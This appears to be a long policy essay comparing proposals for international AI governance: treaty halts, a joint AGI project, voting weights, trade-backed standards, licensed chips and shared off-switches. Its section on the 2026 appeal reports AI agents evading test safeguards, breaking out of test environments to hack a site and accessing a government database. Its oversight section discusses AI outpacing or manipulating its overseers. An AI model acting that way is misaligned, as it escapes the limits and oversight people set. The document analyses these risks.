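Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, takes the technology more seriously than Persuasion does. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent, but called most proposals for governing it premature and warned that heavy regulation could lock in bad outcomes. The November agreement is open to this objection because both council members must agree to any change. If the halt turned out to be a mistake, either member could keep it in force, at least until the other withdrew.

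Even if all these critics are wrong, an obvious alternative is the same agreement with better checks. Independent judges could decide whether an attack was justified. The agreement could require inspectors who refused a training run to give reasons within a month, and let firms and researchers appeal to a tribunal. Changes to the council's own powers could bind only the states that accepted them, while updates to the technical limits would still apply to everyone. None of this would force an unwanted inspection on the United States or China, and the judges could act after an emergency without slowing the response to it. The two governments might still refuse, since they would lose some freedom to use force. But Scher and colleagues' argument about the present course is not a reason to leave these checks out.

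The agreement would also shape what happens after the halt. Scher and colleagues want the halt to end once researchers have a long record of solving safety problems, and they suggest that a globally monitored project might then develop AI cautiously. The council would decide when those conditions were met. By then the American and Chinese governments would have spent years, perhaps decades, receiving every report on the world's large chip clusters and deciding who could build chip factories. They would be in a very strong position to decide who built superintelligence and who controlled it.

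## A joint project to build advanced AI, and the risk that it becomes a world government

Under other proposals, several states would jointly build the most advanced AI, eventually including superintelligence, and forbid everyone else to build it. The immediate goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. Such a project would need inspections and penalties to protect its monopoly. Unlike the IAEA, it would also own the technology it denied to others.

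Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an early version of such a project in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. One highly secure facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, would be the only place allowed to train models with more than about 10^24 operations. Member governments would make cloud-computing companies block larger training runs elsewhere, and would deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out. Any country could join and share the benefits, but the consortium would vet its research before sharing it, even with members. *Taking control* (2023), which adopted the proposal, promised "democratic oversight" of powerful AI. But Hausenloy and colleagues proposed no voting system and left enforcement rules and political feasibility aside.

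Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a much more concrete plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the supply of chips. They would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI. Members would need the project's approval to train any other model with more than 10^27 operations, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's.

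### How a project could become a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that the first project to build AGI could end up ruling the world even if nobody had planned it. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Developers can make AGI follow the instructions they give it.
2. The project's governing board has the final say over those instructions, so it controls the AGI and any later systems that the AGI helps to build.
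3. AGI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence soon follows, a process called an intelligence explosion.
4. Superintelligence gives the project an overwhelming advantage before anyone else can stop it.

The board might then be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army quickly, disarm other countries and stop anyone from building a rival system. It could choose to give up this power, but nobody could force it to.

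Forethought says the outcome depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts, and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. All three are unknown. Someone who gave each premise a 60 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the conclusion a 13 per cent chance. That would be high enough to affect how a charter is designed, but too low to treat world government as the expected result.

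The claim about an overwhelming advantage is probably the most doubtful. An army needs factories, metals and electricity as well as designs, and states with nuclear weapons could threaten war while the project was still building its army. Forethought accepts that other countries might use such threats, or withhold parts for making chips, to obtain a copy of the model. But it says these threats are less likely to work against a joint project, which would include the chip suppliers and face fewer rivals. Including more governments would therefore make a world government more likely, even if it made that government less likely to be a dictatorship.

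The board might also have formal authority without actual control. Engineers at the hired company would run the systems, and the country hosting the computers could send in troops. Whichever had physical control could ignore the board's vote. If developers could not make AGI follow instructions, the board would not rule either, and the danger would be the one MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent.

### The case for several democracies

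Forethought makes tentative recommendations based on this scenario. It claims only that the risk of an accidental world government makes each recommended feature more desirable.

Like Scher and colleagues, the note warns that the owners of a private company could become dictators. It favors governments because companies' rules were not designed for political power. But a state usually has more force than a company, and fewer outsiders can restrain it. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a copy of the note on a discussion forum, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) concede that government leadership might concentrate power further. One reader replied there that elected officials have never been tested with an opportunity to seize so much power so quickly.

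The case for several governments uses a simple model. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the leader of a democracy would try to turn the project into an autocracy. If four such leaders all had to cooperate, the chance would be 0.2^4, or 0.16 per cent.

This is correct only if the four risks are independent. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) found in *Democracy Report 2026* that the United States had lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years, and they listed Britain among the countries becoming more autocratic. Even a 5 per cent chance of a political wave that turned all four leaders at once would make the total risk at least 5 per cent, about 30 times the model's figure. Four governments would still be safer than one, but by much less than the model implies.

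A coalition of democracies could also remain democratic at home while dominating everyone else. The model does not count that as a failure.

### Who would have the votes

Forethought rejects one vote per state because that rule favours small countries, as Tobin's comparison of Iceland with India showed. It says around 100 countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power per person of the United States. That figure is right only if it includes dependent territories, since only about 60 UN members are that small. The objection still holds, because the 97 smallest UN members, with less than 5 per cent of the world's people, could outvote the other 96.

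It also rejects tying votes to population, because after AGI a country might be able to multiply its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens, and take over the project. Forethought wants each country's voting weight fixed instead, though it accepts that fixed weights could become very unfair as populations changed. A reader of the forum copy pointed out that the same tactic could work inside a democracy, where the fastest-growing faction would win the elections and control the country's fixed share of the votes.

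The table compares the three rules. The last column uses the shares in Forethought's plan and assumes that every country outside the nine founders qualifies for its free share.

| | One state, one vote (193 states) | Votes by population | Fixed weights in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5% | 4% | 52% |
| Eight other founders | 4% | 5% | 15% |
| India | 0.5% | 18% | About 1%, plus any it buys |
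| China | 0.5% | 17% | About 1%, plus any it buys |
| All other countries | 94% | 56% | About 8%, plus any they buy |
| Still for sale | – | – | 23% |

Under the plan, votes follow ownership of the project rather than population, and the United States could decide most matters alone. Before any sales, an American would have about 200 times the voting power of an Indian, a larger inequality than the one Forethought objects to in most small states. Even India's 1 per cent stake may give it no vote, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only.

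The usual defence of these weights is that the United States would not join without them. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions, which makes the project more acceptable to the United States and less likely to stall. But if the nine founders voted by population, the United States would still have about 46 per cent of the vote. It would need the support of one fairly large ally, a modest restraint compared with persuading the whole world.

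The decisions that need wider support include what instructions the AI follows, when to deploy a model, whether a country is in good standing, and changes to the treaty. They require two thirds of the votes and, in the main description of the plan, the agreement of six of the nine founders. The plan's draft treaty omits the requirement for the founders' agreement. It also lets companies buy non-voting shares. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or 67.5 per cent of the votes. Under the draft, it could then apparently make even these decisions alone.

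The list of major decisions does not include choosing the project's managers and security staff. One government could therefore appoint the people responsible for preventing that same government from misusing the AI. For these decisions, one leader can act alone, so the risk in the model is again 20 per cent.

Forethought proposes physical checks on the United States. Half the computers would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have switches to shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, and "if technically feasible" divide them among the founders, so that using them required six of the nine. These checks would matter more than the votes if they worked. But the computers must decrypt the weights to run the model, and someone who controlled the building might copy them then or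 disconnect the shutdown switches.

### Leaving out nine-tenths of humanity

The nine founding countries have about 770 million people, or 9 per cent of the world's population. Forethought calls this group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from making all the decisions.

Forethought also argues that adding everyone else would bring only a small improvement. It values having many moral views among those in charge, because some of those people are then likely to be thoughtful and all of them have to compromise. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people increases the number by eight powers of ten, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more.

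The number of people represented is a poor measure of how varied their views are. Suppose a lottery chose 1,000 people from the whole world to govern the project. Counted in powers of ten, they would be only three steps above a dictator, while the nine founding countries' 770 million people would be almost nine steps above. Yet the 1,000 would probably hold a wider range of religious and political views, because the founders include no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and none with a Muslim majority. Each founder's representative might also express only the views of the party in power.

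Forethought also argues that a global democracy could increase the risk of authoritarianism. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 per cent in the countries likely to join the project. The source appears to be Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which gives a median of 31 per cent across all 24 countries. The 64 per cent is probably an average weighted by population, in which India, where 85 per cent approved, has about two fifths of the weight. The question was about governing people's own countries, not the world. When Pew asked people what would improve democracy in their country, no more than 1 per cent in any country suggested replacing it with a nondemocratic system.

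Better evidence for the same worry comes from Nord and colleagues, who estimate that 74 per cent of the world's people live in autocracies, counting India as one. If each government had votes in proportion to its population, autocratic governments would hold about three quarters of them.

None of this answers the claim that people subject to a power are owed a say in how others use it, whether or not their participation would improve the decisions. Rost cites the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. If the project cut a Nigerian company off from advanced chips, the varied moral views of Americans and Germans would give the people who work there no reason to feel like equals. Rost also cites David Estlund's point that knowing better than other people does not give anyone the right to be their boss.

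The strongest reply, which resembles Buchanan and Keohane's objection to relying on the consent of states, is that giving an autocratic government a vote gives its people very little say. That is a reason not to give those governments more power, but it doesn't justify giving their people no say at all. A worldwide assembly chosen by lottery could question the board and publish its objections without giving any dictator a vote. The project could also extend its own method of limited influence to outsiders, for example by requiring the consent of most non-member states before it used AI to disarm one of them. The United States would still control the project's daily work.

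### A charter with an end date

Forethought wants the first arrangement to be temporary because nobody knows how to design a good world government, and people might do better later with AI's help. Under the draft treaty, permanent rules must replace the interim ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

The model for the joint project is Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent from its partners. The interim agreement required the United States to convene talks on a permanent one. These began in 1969, and the permanent agreement, which took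 effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent.

The precedent shows that a powerful state can accept a smaller role on schedule. But the American negotiators expected their lead in satellites to shrink and cared most about the early decisions. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to make this trade if its dominance in AI were growing. By Forethought's argument, the country controlling the first AGI project could have much more power at the end of the interim period than at the beginning.

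The UN Charter is a less encouraging example. Bellion-Jourdan (2026) recounts in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* that countries worried about the veto in 1945 were promised a review within ten years. In 1955 the General Assembly and the Security Council agreed to hold a conference "at an appropriate time". A committee considered when to hold it until the late 1960s but never settled on a date. Any changes would also have needed the approval of all five permanent members, so the countries with the veto lost nothing by waiting.

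Forethought's draft does not specify what happens if the founders miss the deadline. The United States, with more than a third of the votes, could block any amendment that reduced its share. The treaty could instead cut the American share to 40 per cent automatically on a fixed date, unless the other founders agreed to a delay. Similarly, under the Iran deal, sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

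Even an automatic rule needs someone able to enforce it. Rost gives the example of the Roman dictators, whom the Senate appointed for up to six months in an emergency. Cincinnatus gave up the office after sixteen days. Rost thinks the institution worked partly because a dictator's advantage over other Romans was limited, and they could punish one who stayed too long. There might be nobody able to punish a board with superintelligence. The interim board's five years would also cover the whole intelligence explosion if it is as fast as the world-government argument requires.

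### Promises to the countries outside

Countries that feared domination by the project might try to steal its model, rush to build their own or bomb its data centres. Forethought therefore proposes that the project offer benefits to non-member countries that stay below the training limit and do not attack members. These countries would receive part of the profits, access to some of the project's AI, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would exclude non-members that did not meet these conditions from all AI-related trade, and only members would have a right to buy the most advanced chips.

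These benefits give outsiders a reason to cooperate at first. The promise about sovereignty is harder to believe, because it matters most once the project is strong enough to break it. The project would decide which countries were in good standing, and the draft provides no tribunal where a country could challenge that decision. The promise would be more credible if outsiders held some of the shutdown switches, though each switch would also give someone another chance to interfere.

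### When the overseers cannot understand the AI

All these arrangements assume that the board's members can judge what the project is doing. Rost argues that theories of government have always relied on this assumption without stating it. Rulers and ruled may differ in knowledge, but they have broadly similar minds, so citizens can follow a ruler's reasons and recognise an abuse.

Rost divides accountability into transparency, an obligation to explain decisions, and penalties for bad ones. Most central banks are less open than they could be, but legislators with their own economists can still question the governor, see whether inflation is on target and appoint someone else. The other checks therefore still work when one is weak. If an AI were far more capable than its overseers at everything relevant, all three checks could fail together, because the overseers might be unable to understand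 its records, evaluate its explanations or tell whether it deserved a penalty.

Rost distinguishes an AI whose reasoning is hidden from one whose reasoning nobody could follow even if it were visible. Hidden reasoning alone can cause problems. In a 2016 case, Wisconsin's highest court let judges use a secret commercial program that predicted whether offenders would commit further crimes, but only with warnings about its limitations. The program was a simple statistical model that its developer could have explained. Research on how AI systems work may produce tools that expose hidden reasoning, but these would not necessarily make superhuman reasoning understandable.

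Overseers could judge an AI by its results rather than its reasoning, as patients do with a surgeon. Rost thinks this is the most promising route to legitimate authority for an AI, but sees two obstacles. People might not know what would have happened without the AI's decisions, and a very capable system could influence the measures they used to judge it. Some results are also much easier to check than to produce. A simple program can verify a mathematical proof that no human could have found, but a claim that a foreign laboratory will build a dangerous system next year is much harder to check.

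Rost considers the objection that the result is built in, since under theories of democracy citizens must understand their rulers, and a superintelligence is by definition beyond their understanding. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. This shows that the tests do not rule out every powerful body, but it does not fully answer the objection, because none of those institutions has superhuman abilities. The point about checks failing together is more secure because it does not depend on democratic values. A dictator who relied on such an AI would have the same difficulty.

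Rost analyses an AI that holds a governing role, whereas the joint project's board would be human. In practice, the difference could become small. Suppose the AI reported that a country outside the project was secretly training a forbidden system, and that only an immediate cyberattack could stop it. If the evidence consisted of patterns that no analyst could interpret, the board's members would have to trust the AI or do nothing. The voting rules would have little effect, because every member would rely on the same AI's advice. The country whose engineers worked most closely with the AI would have an advantage, since the others could not tell whether those engineers had influenced its advice.

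The board could refuse to use force without evidence that people could check, such as photographs or an inspector's report, though this would cause some delay in an emergency. Rost also suggests having several AI systems check one another. The project's monopoly makes that harder, because the best independent checks would come from rival developers, and the project would forbid them to build equally capable systems. The founders could train separate systems within the project, but systems built with similar data and methods might make the same mistakes. Outside developers could still build weaker models below the training limit. These can partly supervise stronger models, but would probably become less useful as the project's systems moved further ahead.

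## Weaker agencies and divided control: the alternatives debated in 2026

Governments have publicly discussed institutions much weaker than a joint project or an enforced halt. Some researchers would instead keep a strong power, such as the ability to switch off AI chips in any country, but divide it among several holders so that none controls it alone.

### What governments have said

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal for international oversight of the most capable AI models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the official text, mentions recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards. In July, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging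 Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

The signatories want companies to test models before release and let independent experts evaluate them. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). The quoted passage does not mention a power to punish. "Enable verification" might mean sending in international inspectors or only helping governments check each other's tests.

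Anews reported that Støre compared the institution to the IAEA. Stubb also prefers the IAEA model but left the form open because some governments have doubts about the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The organisers chose not to ask for a pause in AI development.

Twenty-two leaders signed the appeal at first, and more than 30 had signed by late October. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, and that the appeal is not binding.

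AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported on 16 September that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head and a candidate for UN Secretary-General, had called for nuclear-style regulation of AI. The comparison could mean the IAEA's inspections, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes of state, or both. The proposal may also have been risky for his candidacy, since the United States opposes even weaker ideas.

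"We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in New Delhi on 20 February, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* shows that he had told the Security Council much the same in September 2025. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reported that he returned to the Council two days after the Finnish and Norwegian appeal and said that Americans' representatives would regulate for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people.

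This argument is serious and close to Dahl's, but it does not address harm that crosses borders. On the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Australian voters have almost no say in how an American company tests its agents.

China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). It has also created its own 38-country organisation, which aims to spread AI in developing countries rather than restrict it. The United States has not ruled out every agreement, since it reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents in September. In Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and large AI companies promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's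 AI Safety Push*, 2026).

Some campaigners think a new institution would distract from quicker remedies. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German digital rights group AlgorithmWatch, said governments were losing control of companies, not of a technology. He argued that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could enforce existing laws against the leading developers now (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

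### Standards backed by trade

Robert Trager (2026), co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made a more detailed proposal in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December. He sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development, so he proposes a body that would set safety standards and rely on national regulators and trade to enforce them.

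His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The leaders of the G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It relies on countries to assess each other's laws and regulators rather than inspecting banks itself, and countries that fall short risk going on a "grey list", which can deter investment and make banking more expensive, as RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026) explains. The worst go on a black list. In June 2026 the FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to the grey list, removed Algeria and Namibia, and kept Iran on the black list, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Action Task Force’s June 2026 Working Group and Plenary* (2026).

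Most of the pressure comes from banks. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can face fines of billions of dollars and lose the relationships it needs to clear payments in dollars, so many banks avoid blacklisted countries altogether. The FATF has 40 members, but about 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards.

Trager's AI body would work in a similar way:

1. Members would agree on standards. These might require outside safety tests, and strict supervision whenever AI systems develop their own successors with little human involvement.
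2. Each government would write the standards into its own law.
3. The body would read those laws, collect data from cloud-computing companies and leading developers, and certify the countries that complied.
4. Members would refuse to trade AI products, chips or chip-making equipment with countries that did not.

For example, the Netherlands could withhold its chip-making machines and South Korea its memory chips. Trager thinks the body could be running within months, and that the United States and China would probably join if their trading partners did. He also expects it to adapt quickly, as the FATF did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the September 11 attacks.

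An article in Fortune (2026) argued in May that finance was a better model than nuclear arms control, because private companies build advanced AI on commercial infrastructure all over the world. Belfield (2024) combined the two models in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would certify national regulators and might eventually inspect data centres. Only countries with certified regulators could import the most advanced chips. Many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, which makes a trade ban easier to enforce. But Belfield warned that the plan would make much less sense if developers could train powerful models with far less computing power or on widely scattered chips.

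Trager's body would have no troops or spies to misuse, and no inspectors who might report to their own governments. It could still do a lot of harm, because a blacklisting punishes a whole country, including people who had no influence over its laws. About four fifths of the jurisdictions that have committed to the FATF's standards are not members, although many belong to associated regional bodies. An AI version would give chip-making countries similar power over other countries, so a blacklisted country would need an independent panel that could review the decision.

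The body would also be least effective against the most powerful states. The FATF benefits from American control over dollar payments, but in AI the United States might be the country others needed to restrain. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would then have to cut off chip supplies to a country they rely on for defence. Reading a country's laws would also not reveal a secret military project. Trager accepts that the system would have gaps and presents it as a foundation for stronger measures.

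Countries that buy AI could also apply pressure. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU countries to admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies meet common safety rules, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The plan would not need American consent, but it would do little about systems that a company or army uses only internally.

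### Governments already decide for other countries

Critics of an international body have to compare it with what happens without one. In June 2026, a US government directive led Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. Americans could at least vote against the government that issued the directive or ask Congress to investigate it, but a company in Kenya or Germany that relied on one of the models had no vote and no delegate to represent it.

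The United States also restricts exports of advanced chips and foreign access to the most powerful models (Ramos 2026, *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*). Kratsios said in February that no country could realistically be self-sufficient in AI, and encouraged other countries to use American technology (The Telegraph India, *We reject global AI governance*). Countries that take this advice will depend on systems that Washington can order a company to switch off. In Grant and Keohane's terms, the American government answers to those who gave it power but not to many of the people it affects. Even a poorly designed international agency might give those people more influence than they have now.

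However, the directive covered only one company's models, so users could turn to its competitors or to models whose weights anyone can download, which no government can switch off remotely. A body with authority over every developer could remove most of these alternatives. The directive therefore supports giving foreigners a say in such orders more than it supports letting one body issue them. A modest treaty could require a government that disables a widely used model abroad to give its reasons and, except in emergencies, some notice. An international panel could then hear complaints from foreign users.

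### Chips that need a licence

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a way to share the power to switch AI off. Manufacturers would fit each advanced AI chip with a small security processor, inside a casing that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor would check that the chip had a current licence digitally signed by a government. If the licence expired and was not replaced, the chip would stop working.

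If only the host country could sign licences, its government could shut down any user it disliked. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting any one of several major states sign. Suppose these were the United States, China, India, France and Brazil. Chips would stop working only if all five refused to sign. If Washington wanted to disable a French company's chips, the company could get a licence from any of the other four, and its own government would probably provide one.

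This gives good protection to anyone with at least one friend among the five. It also lets each of the five protect its own projects indefinitely, much as a veto does on the Security Council. A government could defeat a later shutdown by signing ten-year licences, so the chips would have to reject long ones. Even with three-month licences, a shutdown that all five supported could take up to three months, unless the chips also accepted an order to stop.

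The same hardware could support the opposite rule, a mutual veto, which Aarne and Petrie also discuss. Each bloc of states could disable much of the others' computing power. They don't expect blocs to use the veto often, but the threat would give countries that had fallen behind some leverage to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. However, the veto would also let a single hostile government shut down a large part of another country's AI.

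They suggest some limits on what any group of states could do. Small clusters could always run, and so could models that authorities had once approved as safe. A hospital could then keep using an approved model during a political dispute. The controls should also apply only to specialised AI chips, not to people's phones or laptops.

None of this would work unless rival states trusted the chips. Overseers from each bloc could watch the factories, and testers could take some finished chips apart. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, testing one chip in every 1,000 produced would give a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of them. Two blocs could also each supply a security processor, and the chip would run only if both gave the same result. One country could still secretly learn to unlock its chips while everyone else's stayed locked. Chips already in use don't have these locks,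 so governments would have to track them in other ways.

### Many hands on the off-switch

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would give both a central body and its member states the power to halt dangerous work. It develops an idea from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected rival powers to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI. Each would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to achieving it, first by hacking and, as a last resort, with missiles.

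Under the newer proposal, an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the world's most powerful AI chips in a few secure facilities, where AI development would continue under its supervision. It could stop a project by cutting off access to those chips. Member states would also monitor the facilities and share off-switches, and in extreme cases they could intervene alone. Governments could still halt the central body's work if a faction captured it, and both the body and the other members could act against a country that cheated.

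This fills a gap in Forethought's plan for a joint project, which gives most outsiders no switch. But an off-switch cannot stop a stolen copy of a model running elsewhere. A government could also use the switch for blackmail, by threatening to halt everyone's work unless it received money or political concessions.

The proposal also recommends that European states form an early coalition and announce, in deliberately ambiguous terms, what would make them intervene. Ambiguity can help deterrence, because a rival that doesn't know the exact limit may stay well away from it. But it is bad for accountability, because nobody can later show that an intervention broke a standard the government never clearly stated. Intervention by one state also raises the same problem as MIRI's treaty, under which an attacking government could block a finding that it had acted wrongly.

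The central body would copy the streamlined decision-making of the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries founded in 1951. The Community could fine companies, but it also had a court that could annul its decisions. That court later became the European Court of Justice, which ruled for Yassin Kadi. An AI body that copied the Community's streamlined decision-making would also have good reason to copy its court.

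### Five key-holders

The licensing scheme and the multi-sovereign strategy both depend on how many parties must agree to a shutdown. Suppose five states each hold a key to a large AI facility. When somebody wants a wrongful shutdown, each key-holder has a 10 per cent chance of having been captured by them, in which case it will turn its key. When a shutdown is justified, each key-holder has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, perhaps because it doubts the evidence or wants to protect an ally. For now, assume they decide independently.

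If one key is enough, a wrongful shutdown fails only when all five key-holders are honest, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. If all five keys are necessary, the chance is 1 in 100,000, the same as for the five consenting parties in the surveillance example. The figures in the other rows of the table are the summed chances of every combination of dishonest key-holders that provides enough keys.

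| Keys needed | Wrongful shutdown succeeds | Justified shutdown succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 33% |

The licensing scheme belongs in the bottom row, because work stops only if all five states refuse a licence. It almost eliminates wrongful shutdowns, but it also prevents two thirds of justified ones. The top row covers systems in which any member can stop the work alone, such as Aarne and Petrie's mutual veto or the last resort in the multi-sovereign strategy.

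Three keys give the best result if wrongful shutdowns and failures to carry out justified ones are equally harmful and the occasions for them arise equally often. Moving from three keys to two makes a wrongful shutdown 7.3 percentage points more likely and a failure to carry out a justified one 5.1 points less likely. Two keys are therefore better than three if failing to stop a dangerous project is more than about 1.4 times as bad as stopping a safe one. One key is best only if that failure is more than about 51 times as bad, a ratio that someone who thinks the danger is human extinction might well accept. Five keys are best only if a wrongful shutdown is about 900 times as bad as a missed one. That would be hard to defend, since the main effect of a shutdown is to leave computers idle for a while.

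The number of key-holders required could also depend on how long the shutdown lasts. Any two might be able to stop the facility for three days, after which it would restart unless a third agreed. Under the starting assumptions, an attempt at a wrongful pause would succeed 8.1 per cent of the time, and an attempt at a longer wrongful shutdown less than 1 per cent of the time. A justified pause would succeed 99 per cent of the time. The rule would also need to prevent the same two states from ordering a new pause every three days.

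### When one state can press the others

Key-holders are unlikely to be independent in practice. In 2002 the United States used its financial influence to help remove the head of the chemical weapons agency. More recently, the State Department was drafting a letter telling allies to choose a side in the AI race, according to a Reuters report cited in Logos Press' *Geopolitical rivalry is slowing global AI regulation*. Five keys held by the United States and four countries that depend on it for defence would provide much less protection than the table suggests.

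Suppose one of the five key-holders is a powerful state. If it is captured, it presses the other four to join a wrongful shutdown, and each one that would have refused has a 50 per cent chance of giving in. Each of the four then has a 55 per cent chance of turning its key, instead of 10 per cent. If all five keys are required, the chance of a wrongful shutdown becomes 0.1 × 0.55^4, or about 0.9 per cent, which is roughly 900 times the earlier figure. If only three are required, the chance rises from 0.86 to 7.9 per cent.

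Pressure can also prevent a justified shutdown. Suppose that when the powerful state refuses, perhaps because the dangerous project is its own, each of the others that would have agreed has a 50 per cent chance of backing down. A three-key shutdown then succeeds 81 per cent of the time instead of 94. A five-key shutdown still succeeds 33 per cent of the time, because the powerful state's refusal would block it even without pressure on the others.

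Key-holders can also make the same mistake without any pressure. If all five rely on one country's satellite images, a forged or misread image could mislead them all. Adding more keys would then give little extra protection, but giving the key-holders separate sources of intelligence would help.

Giving the keys to rival governments makes it harder for one government to control them all, but rivals are also more likely to refuse a justified shutdown. If each holder's chance of refusing rose from 20 to 40 per cent, the three keys needed would be turned only 68 per cent of the time. Having independent judges or technical regulators hold the keys instead of ministers might avoid some of that loss. A judge with secure tenure is harder to threaten than a minister whose country needs a trade deal, and has less reason to protect an ally's project. But the government would still control the building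 where the judge worked, so this protection would be strongest in countries where governments already obey their courts.
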